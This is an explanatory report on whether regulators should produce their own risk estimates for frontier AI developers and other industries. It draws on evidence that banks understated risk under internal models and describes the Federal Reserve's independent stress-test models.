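# Regulators producing their own risk estimates when companies gain from reporting low risk

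## Why a company's own risk estimate may not be enough

Governments allow companies to do many things that could kill or ruin other people, such as flying passengers, running nuclear reactors, lending out deposits and selling new drugs. In some of these industries, a regulator sets a limit on the risk it will accept. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps to the limit, because risk can't be measured directly and has to be estimated from tests, accident records, models and expert judgement. The company usually produces this estimate itself, and it makes more money if the estimate is low.

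Some regulators deal with this problem by reading the company's work, some make the company pay for outside checkers, and a few build their own models. The problem now also arises in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that developers build on them. In this report, a company estimate is the risk figure or rating that a regulated company produces about its own product or activity. A regulator-side estimate is a figure that the regulator produces with its own model, inputs or measurements.

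### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination, such as a maximum yearly chance that an accident kills a member of the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, regulators commonly ask operators to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably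 practicable".

Regulators cannot enforce limits as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by counting accidents. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 3 million hours a year, so at that rate it would average more than 300 years between failures. If the design were ten times worse than the limit, the average would still be about 33 years. Regulators therefore nearly always compare the limit with a calculated figure, which depends on who calculated it and how.

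Whether a company's estimate is enough also depends on what the limit covers. US rocket-launch regulators once capped the risk from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) at 30 in a million, then switched to a single cap of 100 in a million for all three together. The switch barely changed the overall strictness, but it changed what an estimate had to measure, from the risk of each hazard to their combined risk.

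Another kind of limit is the capability threshold, a level of AI model ability at which the developer must add safety measures. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that these are the most common thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, largely because developers can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate the likelihood of a disaster.

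But the risk from a model depends not only on its capabilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Testing a model against it may be fairly straightforward, but setting it requires a risk estimate.

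Choosing a risk limit and estimating the risk are separate jobs. Some members of an OECD expert group made this distinction at a November 2024 meeting, calling the first a normative matter and the second an empirical one (OECD, 2025). A parliament could set the limit after long public debate and still not know whether a particular reactor or AI model meets it.

### How a limit gives companies a reason to estimate low

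Koessler and colleagues start from how a risk threshold works in practice. A company estimates the risk of what it wants to do and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is below the limit, the company may go ahead. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Setting the limit in advance prevents a company that has already spent heavily on a product from finding reasons to call almost any level of risk acceptable. But the company is then under pressure to produce a low estimate, since that is now the easiest way to end the delay and launch.

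This pressure can distort estimates because they depend so much on judgement. Frontier AI has few past incidents to count, so estimators fall back on modelling and expert opinion. The events that matter most are rare and extreme, and even developers have a poor understanding of why their systems fail. Koessler and colleagues also list several choices of scope that anyone writing an AI risk threshold has to make, including the period over which harm counts and the baseline for measuring added risk. A company left to make these choices itself could lower its estimate without reporting a false number. Developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an estimate that counts only harm within 12 months could miss most of the danger. The company could also choose a baseline in which competitors' models are already available, and conclude that its own model adds very little risk.

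So companies gain from low estimates and have the leeway to produce them, with what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility". A regulator that mandates risk thresholds must therefore check, case by case, whether a company's estimates are sound. It can require the company to show its reasoning, for example in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Even so, Koessler and colleagues write that verifying compliance "may necessitate regulators to conduct their own risk estimates".

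They say in a single sentence that regulators "may" need to produce their own risk estimates, but don't explain when this would be necessary or what a regulator would then have to do. They also give no data on how often companies understate their risk. Their argument is about incentives, and the best evidence that firms act on such incentives comes from banks that calculate their own capital requirements.

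A company that misjudges a catastrophic risk may face lawsuits and lose its customers, which gives it some reason to want an accurate estimate. The strength of that reason depends on who would bear the harm. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect market incentives to push AI developers to spend too little on safety, and they worry most about harm to outsiders. When an estimate is above the limit, people look again for mistakes and overcautious assumptions, but they usually don't when it is below. A team that rechecks only the unwelcome estimates will tend to underestimate the risk, even if it is honest.

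Even a perfectly honest company would have to guess at some of what goes into a risk estimate, because only intelligence agencies have that information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors (how many there are, what they can do, what they want) and about society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues use this to explain why AI risk is so hard to estimate, but it also bears on who should do the estimating. A regulator working alone would lack the company's information, and even the government's own information may be spread across several departments.

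Some remedies cost much less than having the regulator produce its own estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to use more assessors, from outside the firm and with more varied backgrounds. They also suggest breaking a risk into separate events and giving each event to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate the AI model's effect on ideation, another its effect on acquiring the agent, and others its effect on magnification (producing enough of the agent), formulation and release.

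### Five factors, each a third too low

Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that one model's true added risk is 4 in 10,000, the product of five factors. The first is the chance that some group forms a workable plan with the model's help within a year. Each of the others is the chance that the group completes one further step, given that it has completed the earlier ones. The figures in the table are illustrative. In the right-hand column, the company has lowered every factor by a third.

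| Step | True value | Company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Acquisition | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Magnification | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Formulation | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Release | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Product of all five | 4 in 10,000 | 0.53 in 10,000 |

Lowering each of the five factors by a third multiplies the overall estimate by about 0.13, so the company reports a risk of 0.53 in 10,000. That is a little over half the limit, although the model's actual risk is four times the limit. No single entry looks wrong. If reasonable experts could put the formulation step anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, a reviewer has no good grounds for objecting to a value of 0.13 for that step. Lowering each factor by only a quarter would still have brought the estimate under the limit.

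Splitting the estimate into steps makes this kind of shading easier if the same people estimate every step. With ten factors instead of five, they could hide the same fourfold excess by lowering each one by about 13 percent. The longer breakdown would look more careful while giving a motivated estimator more factors to adjust.

Getting the total below the limit is harder when a different assessor estimates each factor. If one assessor lowers one factor by a third, the total falls from 4 to 2.7 in 10,000, still far above the limit. If three of the five do so, it falls to about 1.2, so it takes four to get below the limit. To do this deliberately, they would need some idea of what the others had written and how far the total had to fall, and an assessor who sees only the formulation step knows neither. Honest mistakes also tend to offset one another, because one person guesses high where another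 guesses low.

This assumes that the assessors are independent. If the company picks five people who share its outlook, or gives all five the same optimistic briefing about the model, they may all err in the same direction, in which case the factor of 0.13 applies again. Separate assessors also don't account for a route to harm that the company left out of the breakdown, since they answer only the questions they are given.

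### Four depths of checking

A regulator who doubts the figure of 0.53 in 10,000 could look into it at several depths, and the cost rises with each.

The check that takes the least work is reading the company's reasoning. A reviewer goes through the safety case and asks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. This would expose a gap in the argument, or a test that is irrelevant to the claim it is supposed to support. The reviewer would probably accept the example, since every entry in the table is defensible on its own. This check still requires expertise. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better placed to judge what a company has done than to write detailed rules for it. They would let regulators rely on outside experts at first, but want them eventually to be able to make these judgements in-house.

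In an audit, an outside party asks for the raw test results, finds out who supplied each factor and compares successive drafts. The auditors in this example might discover that the release figure fell from 0.10 to 0.067 a week after somebody first multiplied the five numbers together. But an audit mainly establishes whether the company did what it claims to have done. If its staff sincerely believed in the low values from the start, the records will be in order and the auditors may have nothing to report. Whether outsiders read the company's document or audit it, the company's estimate is still the only one they have.

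The regulator can get a second estimate with moderate effort by re-running the company's risk model with other inputs, which government intelligence can help supply. Suppose an agency's knowledge of violent groups justifies raising the first factor back to 0.50. The total rises from 0.53 to 0.79 in 10,000, which is still under the limit. The regulator would need well-grounded values for two of the five factors to push the total over the limit, to about 1.2 in 10,000. A regulator with independent knowledge of only one factor could therefore still pass the AI model. Re-running also keeps the structure of the company's risk model, so if the company never considered attackers who steal the AI model and remove its safeguards, changing the inputs won't add them.

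If a company's risk estimate leaves out a route to harm, a regulator needs an independent model to find the omission reliably. The regulator identifies the possible routes to harm itself, gathers its own data and calculates a figure without relying on the company's analysis. This takes specialists, money and access, and the figure may still be wrong. The thin data and untested methods that give a company room to shade its estimate also make the regulator's estimate uncertain. Two competent teams could reach honest estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and someone would then have to decide which one to use.

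The most serious objection to regulators producing their own estimates for AI is that such estimates are unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues largely agree that they are. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions about AI without settling them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. That would also make a regulator's job easier, since a government can test a model's abilities without estimating how many attackers there are. Participants made a similar point at a discussion held at the AI Action Summit by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The OECD's blog post about the event, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also records doubts that limits like aviation's could carry over to a technology so new and so general. Other participants replied that nuclear power was still new when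 people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a reason to start developing the methods, but it doesn't make today's AI risk estimates more accurate.

### Expert opinion on who should check

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. The statement that AI companies may downplay the risks of their systems, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds received a mean rating of 1.44. At least 72 percent of those who rated it must have agreed, since the highest possible rating was 2 and anyone who did not agree gave it 0 or less.

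On who should verify whether an AI system exceeds a threshold, the means were lower and closer together:

| Who should verify | Mean agreement (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
| State actors | 0.89 |
| AI companies, by self-assessment | 0.79 |
| Third-party auditors, accredited or not | 0.46 |

By the same reasoning, at least 64 percent favoured accredited third parties. The gap between the first and last rows suggests that accreditation mattered a great deal to respondents. Governments and the companies themselves received surprisingly similar support, given how many of the same people expected companies to downplay risks. Respondents could endorse several verifiers, so some may have wanted companies to assess themselves first and someone else to check afterwards.

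A smaller survey supports the same conclusion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) drew on 76 experts and lists third-party audits before deployment among the three measures that stood out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 51 and 78 percent of the same experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk. However, an outside body could set the threshold while the company still produced the risk estimate.

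The larger survey has some weaknesses as evidence. Respondents agreed only that companies "may" downplay risks, so the score doesn't show how often this would happen or by how much. Schuett and colleagues recruited mainly from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, and his two co-authors on that paper gave feedback on the survey, so it is not a fully independent test of the paper's argument. Respondents also shared the paper's doubts about method. The statement that a lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set and evaluate scored 1.23. None of the 98 statements addressed whether those who verify a threshold should produce a new estimate or only check the company's.

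## Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and these estimates help determine how much capital the law requires them to hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. When borrowers default, the shareholders take the losses first, and the bank fails once its capital is gone. Governments set a minimum because shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so other people would pay for much of the failure, and insured depositors have little reason to watch how a bank lends.

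Banking is a good industry for testing whether companies understate risk, because central banks record banks' risk estimates for each loan and which borrowers later defaulted. Researchers can compare the estimates banks reported when a low figure saved them money with those they reported when it didn't.

### From default probability to capital

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, writes the standards that national rules follow. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent, and banks needed capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted amount, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was. This encouraged banks to pick the riskier borrowers in a group, because they paid more interest and lending to them required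 no extra capital.

The second agreement, Basel II, took effect in 2007 and let banks choose between two approaches. Under the standard approach, most company loans in Germany kept their fixed risk weight. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank could use its own statistical models, called internal models, once its supervisor had approved them. Their most important output is the probability that a borrower will default within a year, which a formula in the Basel rules converts into a risk weight. In the advanced version of this approach, the bank also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and how much of that the bank will lose.

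The loans that Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* had a median default probability of 0.38 percent. At that probability, the formula gives a risk weight of 65 percent, which requires €5.19 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending. If the right probability was 0.54 percent, the bank should have held €6.09. With €1 billion of capital, a bank can lend about €19.3 billion at the lower requirement and €16.4 billion at the higher one. The lower estimate lets it earn interest on nearly €3 billion of extra loans without raising more money from shareholders.

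Under the formula, the capital requirement rises most steeply with default probability for the safest borrowers. Raising the probability from 0.06 to 0.53 percent more than triples the requirement, from €1.90 to €6.10 per €100. A bank that wants to hold less capital therefore gains most by understating the default probability of loans that already look very safe.

### German loans under two sets of rules

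Germany introduced the new rules in stages, which let Behn and colleagues compare loans within the same bank. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use internal models, and these 45 accounted for about half of the loans. Each of them divided its loans into portfolios and could switch a portfolio to internal models only after the supervisor had approved the models for it. The bank had to show that it had already used those models internally for at least three years, and the examiners had a long queue. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not, and it reported a default probability for both.

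The German central bank's credit register supplied about 297,000 yearly observations of these banks' loans from 2008 to 2012. The averages were:

| | Internal models | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight from the formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported lower risk for loans where their estimates were used to set capital requirements, but those loans defaulted more often. The estimates for these loans were too low in all five years, which included a recession and a recovery. At the same banks, estimates for standard-approach loans roughly matched the default rate in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

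Averages like these could reflect different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for firms that borrowed from two banks at once. One bank had already moved its loan to the internal approach, while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same risk of default, because German loan contracts commonly put a firm in default on all its loans if it defaults on one. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when the bank used them to calculate capital for the loan. The 22 percent figure comes from a regression that also accounts for how optimistic or cautious each bank was in general that year.

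In the same year, banks charged the same firm interest rates one to two percentage points higher on the loans for which they reported less risk. This suggests that they knew about the risk and charged for it. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of default probabilities, because it rests on only 1,677 observations and Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, so they couldn't have made this comparison.

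### Larger gaps where banks gained more

An honest modelling error should not depend on how much a bank gains from it, so Behn and colleagues checked whether the gap was wider where banks gained more from a low estimate. They sorted the internal-model loans into four equal groups by reported default probability, then calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if they had used each group's actual default rate.

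| Reported default probability | Actual rate as a multiple of reported | Capital at reported probability (€bn) | Capital at actual rate (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | almost 10 | 10.8 | 35.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| All loans | | 45.6 | 80.3 |

The shortfall is €34.7 billion, or 76 percent of the capital that the banks' own estimates required for the unsecured part of these loans. About 70 percent of it comes from the loans that looked safest. Behn and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The shortfall is much larger than a 22 to 29 percent difference would suggest, partly because the calculation compares estimates with actual defaults instead of with another bank's estimates, and partly because so much of the lending was in the range where a small increase in estimated risk raises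 required capital sharply.

Random error would produce some of the pattern in the table. Sorting loans by their estimates puts accidental underestimates into the lowest group, so that group's estimates would be too low even if every bank were honest. But sorting also puts accidental overestimates into the highest group, and the estimates there were still below the actual default rate.

Comparing banks with each other avoids this difficulty. Among loans under the internal approach, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same firm in the same year than banks with more capital. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Larger banks, however, understated default probabilities less, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

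The results were also weaker for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks hesitated to report a low figure when the supervisor could compare it with an independent one. This is weak evidence that a second estimate makes banks report more honestly, because only 0.1 percent of the firms had such a rating.

### Whether banks misreported deliberately

Across 7,685 observations of existing borrowers, Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimated default probability when the borrowers' loans moved to the internal approach. If banks had simply lowered their estimates to save capital, these probabilities should have fallen.

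The understatement came mainly from new lending. By 2009, the estimates for internal-model loans made in the 12 months after the 2007 reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the estimates for those made in the 12 months before it. By 2010, the difference was about one percentage point. Standard-approach loans showed no such difference.

So banks did not lower their risk estimates across the whole loan book, but they could still have understated the risk of new loans. A supervisor would notice a sudden fall in the estimated risk of existing borrowers, whereas an underestimate is harder to see when a bank is assessing a new loan. A bank could lower an estimate without changing its approved model by ignoring bad news that a loan officer had heard about a firm's managers or competitors. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud, but they think that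 banks exploited the discretion the rules gave them.

Behn and colleagues also consider an explanation in which no bank deliberately understates risk. Every bank's model is too optimistic about some firms. The bank with the most optimistic estimate for a firm needs the least capital to lend to it, so it can offer good terms and win the business. The register then contains that bank's estimate of the firm's risk, which will tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but a bank that believed its own estimates would have had no reason to charge these borrowers more. Even so, different people may have set the interest rates and chosen the model's inputs, in which case a bank could have priced the risk correctly without anyone deciding to under-report it.

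Other explanations fit the evidence less well. If banks had put their most flattering models through approval first, the older loans in those portfolios should have shown the same bias as the new ones, and they didn't. Risk weights were lower and losses higher under the advanced version, where banks estimate more of the inputs, than under the simpler one. The extra freedom should have reduced the bias if approved models had gone stale because banks weren't free to change them. This comparison uses plain averages, and the sample was too small to confirm it with stricter controls. The gap in default rates between the two groups stayed fairly constant in good years and bad, which counts against the idea that the higher interest rates compensated banks for the risk that loans would default together in a recession.

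It is unclear why the supervisors, who had approved every model, let this happen. The evidence is consistent both with their being too close to the banks and with their being outmatched. They had to examine hundreds of models one at a time, and a single portfolio contains too few defaults to reliably show that a model understates risk. In the safest-looking group of loans, the reported default probability averaged about 0.06 percent and the true one about 0.53 percent. If defaults are independent, a portfolio of 100 such loans will have no defaults in 59 percent of years. Behn and colleagues could see the problem because they pooled the loans of 45 banks.

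### American banks rating the same loans

In the United States, regulators collect data on large loans that several banks make jointly, including each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records for 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. They compared each bank's estimates with the median estimate for the same loan to see which banks regularly reported lower ones.

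Banks with less capital reported less risk. The default probabilities reported by low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change a typical loan's risk-weighted amount by 33 percent. A slide presentation of the same study, also titled *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, gives a maximum of 20 percent, so the exact size is uncertain. The published version, Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), also found that banks with less capital reported less risk.

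The link with capital also appeared within individual banks over time, which makes it hard to attribute to a permanently optimistic culture at some banks. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, as one would expect if those banks left out information that they used when setting the rates.

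Plosser and Santos found that banks understated risk more on riskier loans, which conflicts with the German study, where Behn and colleagues found more understatement on safer loans. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, suggests that supervisors in the two countries may check for different things, which would let banks get away with different kinds of understatement.

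Banks can also disagree honestly about risk. In a 2013 Federal Reserve Board paper, Firestone and Rezende estimated that, for an identical portfolio, the bank with the highest estimates of loss after default would need twice the capital of the bank with the lowest. They add that banks may differ for legitimate reasons, such as how they manage and measure credit risk. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues also trace disagreement between lenders partly to differences in their models. A low estimate therefore proves little on its own, but a recurring pattern of low estimates at banks that are short of capital is stronger evidence that banks are understating risk deliberately.

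### Track records and rare events

A supervisor can also compare a bank's forecasts with its later results, which is called back-testing. This works best for the shares, bonds and other assets that the bank trades every day. For these, the bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 percent of days. Over 250 trading days, its losses should exceed that figure an average of 2.5 times if the forecast is accurate, and ten times if the true rate is 4 percent.

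A year of trading is enough to tell these two banks apart fairly well. A supervisor that investigates every bank with five or more excesses will wrongly suspect the accurate bank about 11 percent of the time and miss the other about 3 percent of the time, assuming each day's result is independent. The Basel rules also penalize excesses by raising a bank's capital requirement as they accumulate.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks under-reported their trading risk when they were short of capital. In the quarter after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own reported limits substantially more often. The paper's first draft (2014) reported three times as many of these excesses after a fall of one standard deviation. The under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under strain, which made the banks' figures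 "least informative precisely during periods when accurate risk measurement is most important" (World Economic Forum, *Is bank risk under-reported?*, 2015).

Banks can lower their reported trading risk without falsifying anything because they choose, for example, how to simulate losses and how many years of past prices to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that these choices systematically affected the reported risk and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. But Colliard cites two earlier studies that found banks overstated their trading risk before the financial crisis, and one of them suggests that the penalties had made banks cautious.

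Back-testing loans is harder, because each forecast covers a year and defaults are few. For rare disasters, back-testing is close to useless. Consider a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of a biological attack, and an activity whose true risk is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. That activity has a 99.0 percent chance of going ten years without an event, compared with 99.9 percent for an activity exactly at the limit. Ten years without an event therefore give a regulator almost no evidence about whether an activity meets the limit or exceeds it tenfold. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one event at the higher risk, the regulator would have to watch the activity for about 3,000 years, or watch 300 similar and independent activities for a decade.

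### The hidden-model problem

Colliard gives two reasons why a bank's risk estimate might be wrong. One is model risk, where nobody knows the right model and the bank makes an honest mistake. The other is what he calls the hidden-model problem, where the bank knows which model is right but can choose to report a more favourable one. Better statistics can help with the first problem but not the second.

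His remedy is to penalise a bank when it has losses that were unlikely under the model it reported. Here is a simplified version of his argument, with made-up numbers. A safe bank has a 95 percent chance of low losses, and a risky bank has a 60 percent chance. The safe bank could earn €10 million under the standard approach and the risky bank €8 million, so each will use the internal approach only if it expects to earn at least that much.

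The supervisor offers two deals. A bank that reports the risky model keeps €8 million whatever happens. A bank that reports the safe model keeps €10.5 million if its losses are low and nothing if they are high. A safe bank has a 95 percent chance of low losses, so it expects about €10 million from reporting the safe model and chooses that deal. A risky bank has only a 60 percent chance of low losses, so it would expect €6.3 million from pretending to be safe, which is less than the €8 million it keeps by reporting truthfully.

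The scheme depends on the two models making different predictions about losses that the supervisor will observe. If the risky bank had a 90 percent chance of low losses, it would pretend to be safe, because doing so would earn it about €9.5 million.

A deeper difficulty is that two models may agree about ordinary years and differ only about catastrophes. A bank that reports the more optimistic model is allowed to operate with very little capital, so a loss large enough to show that the model was wrong also bankrupts the bank, and the supervisor can no longer fine it. Colliard gives the example of Dexia, which reported good capital ratios before losses led to its nationalisation. The same difficulty would arise with any company that a disaster would put out of business.

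Colliard works out three alternatives for a supervisor, all unattractive. The supervisor could promise to pay the shareholders of failed banks only if those banks had reported high risk. Banks would then report honestly, but the payments would be bailouts. It could require so much capital that every bank would survive a loss big enough to expose a false model, but safe banks would then lend less than they should. Or it could let banks that report high risk keep extra profit, at public expense.

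All of this assumes that the supervisor wants accurate risk estimates. In the later published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, supervisors discourage false reports by auditing the models. But a national supervisor may prefer lower capital requirements than the international rules set, and it will then tolerate biased models.

### How supervisors responded

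The European Central Bank took over supervision of many of the banks in the German study. In 2013 it reviewed the loans of 25 German banks, which afterwards had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans. According to Behn and colleagues, the additions tended to be larger at banks with a greater share of loans under internal models, though the correlation was modest (0.33).

From 2017 to 2021, the central bank checked whether internal models that supervisors had already approved met the rules. The review involved around 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. It was an audit, and the banks kept using their models.

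The Basel Committee responded, also in 2017, by restricting banks' internal models. It raised the minimum default probability that a bank may enter and narrowed the choice of estimation methods. It also introduced an output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give.

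The German figures give a rough idea of how much a floor could achieve. At a flat weight of 100 percent, the €1,003 billion of unsecured loans in the study would have required about €80 billion of capital, which happens to be almost exactly the amount implied by actual defaults. The banks' own estimates produced €45.6 billion. A floor of 72.5 percent would have raised that to €58 billion, closing a little over a third of the gap. This comparison is rough because the real floor applies to all of a bank's assets together and the standard weights have changed since the study.

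Adoption of the 2017 package has been slow. When Behn and colleagues wrote in 2021, major jurisdictions had yet to apply it, and bank lobby groups were resisting it. The European Union's 2024 capital law phases in the floor, from 50 percent in 2025 to 72.5 percent in 2030. In the United States, the federal banking agencies proposed new capital rules on March 19, 2026, as lawyers at Simpson Thacher reported on a Columbia Law School blog.

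Colliard thinks simple floors are the wrong tool. He mainly analyses the leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital that ignores risk, but his argument also covers floors on risk weights. A floor restricts the banks with the lowest reported risk, and some of those are safe. They lend less, so interest rates rise. This makes lending more profitable for riskier banks above the floor, which gives them more reason to report an optimistic model and expand. He would rather use penalties where they can work, and otherwise make capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk across the whole range, so that every bank gains less from understating its risk.

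This is a theoretical result, and he doesn't measure how large the effect would be in practice. When his model has only one bank, a floor always reduces misreporting, and the perverse effect appears only when banks compete for the same borrowers. Behn and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their evidence and favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion.

Supervisors could also supply the models themselves, as the Federal Reserve does in its stress tests. Behn and colleagues expect that this would make risk estimates less biased downward, but they doubt it would solve the problem. Banks would learn which loans were riskier than the official model estimated, and make more of them.

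## The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Every year the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), uses its own models to estimate how much the largest American banks would lose in a severe recession. The estimates help set the banks' capital requirements. Congress ordered these stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis. A bank can't improve its result by adopting a more optimistic model, because the Fed doesn't use the bank's forecasts. But a bank that knew how the Fed's models worked could buy assets whose risk the models underestimate, so for years the Fed kept most of the details secret. The banks objected, and the Fed has now agreed to publish its models.

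### From a hypothetical recession to a capital requirement

The Fed first writes a recession scenario with 28 economic variables. This is not a forecast. In the 2026 scenario, published in February, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property loses 39 percent of its value (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks that trade on a large scale must also absorb a sudden market shock, and some must absorb the default of the trading partner whose failure would cause them the largest loss.

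The banks send the Fed detailed monthly, quarterly and annual reports on their loans, securities and trading positions. The Fed runs this data and the scenario through 21 models, which it describes in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). For most kinds of loan, the Fed multiplies three numbers for each quarter: the probability of default, the amount owed at default and the share of that amount the bank won't recover. If $10 billion of loans have a 2 percent chance of defaulting in a quarter, and the bank would lose 40 percent of the amount owed, the projected loss is $80 million. Default probabilities generally rise as the scenario worsens.

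Other models project trading losses, running costs and the income that offsets the losses. The Fed assumes a bank keeps lending throughout, so no bank can pass the test by planning to shrink when its customers most need credit.

The calculation gives the bank's capital ratio (its shareholders' capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets) in each of nine quarters. The Fed takes the drop from the starting ratio to the lowest one and adds a year of planned dividends. The result is the bank's stress capital buffer, which can't be less than 2.5 percent and is added to the 4.5 percent minimum that applies to every bank.

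Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio falls from 12.8 to 9.8 percent in the test, and its planned dividends equal 0.5 percent of those assets, so its buffer is 3.5 percent, or $35 billion. If the Fed's models had projected another $5 billion of losses after tax, the buffer would have been $40 billion. Banks care so much about the details of the models because, above the 2.5 percent floor, each extra dollar of projected loss adds about a dollar to the capital they must hold.

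In June 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks it tested would lose about $708 billion, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on business loans. Income would offset much of this. The banks' combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026). A bank whose ratio fell by the same 1.6 points would be at the floor unless its dividends exceeded 0.9 percent. If it were at the floor, small errors in the Fed's models would not change its requirement.

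### What the Fed takes from the banks, and what the work involves

Under the Fed's written policy, its projections should be independent of the banks' own. The Fed also calculates risk-weighted assets under the standard approach, so the results don't depend on the biased internal models that German and American banks used for their loans.

The Fed still depends on the banks for data. They report the features of each loan, the reserves they have already set aside and the contents of their trading books. They also report how much their trading positions would gain or lose if, for example, interest rates moved by a given amount. Banks usually need a pricing model to calculate this, so the figures reflect some of their own judgement. But an examiner can check most of the other data against loan files, which is far easier than checking a forecast.

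Even though the banks supply the data, the Fed has a lot to do. Besides the loan and trading models, it projects 24 components of income and expense. Some loan models also need state or county figures, which the Fed has to derive from its national scenario. It must check, update and defend all of this work. The 2025 proposal to publish the models fills 98 pages of the government's official journal, not counting the technical documentation. It lists 16 contacts from three divisions of the Fed, including economists, financial analysts and lawyers. The list doesn't show how many people run the test, but it suggests the range of skills a regulator needs.

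Compiling the reports takes work for the banks too, but most of the data is already in their systems, and the Fed has the legal power to demand it.

### Two estimates of the same recession

The largest banks must also run their own stress tests using the Fed's scenario, so the banks and the Fed each produce estimates for the same hypothetical event. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed compared its estimate of loan-loss provisions with banks' estimates. Provisions are the money banks set aside from income to cover loans they expect to go bad. The Fed's total for the severe scenario was similar to the total from banks that use the current US accounting standard.

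On this measure, the banks as a group don't seem to understate their losses much. The German results are very different, but so are the incentives. An American bank saves no capital by projecting low losses in its own stress test, because the Fed's figure determines the buffer. Banks also see the Fed's results every year and may adjust their own projections towards them.

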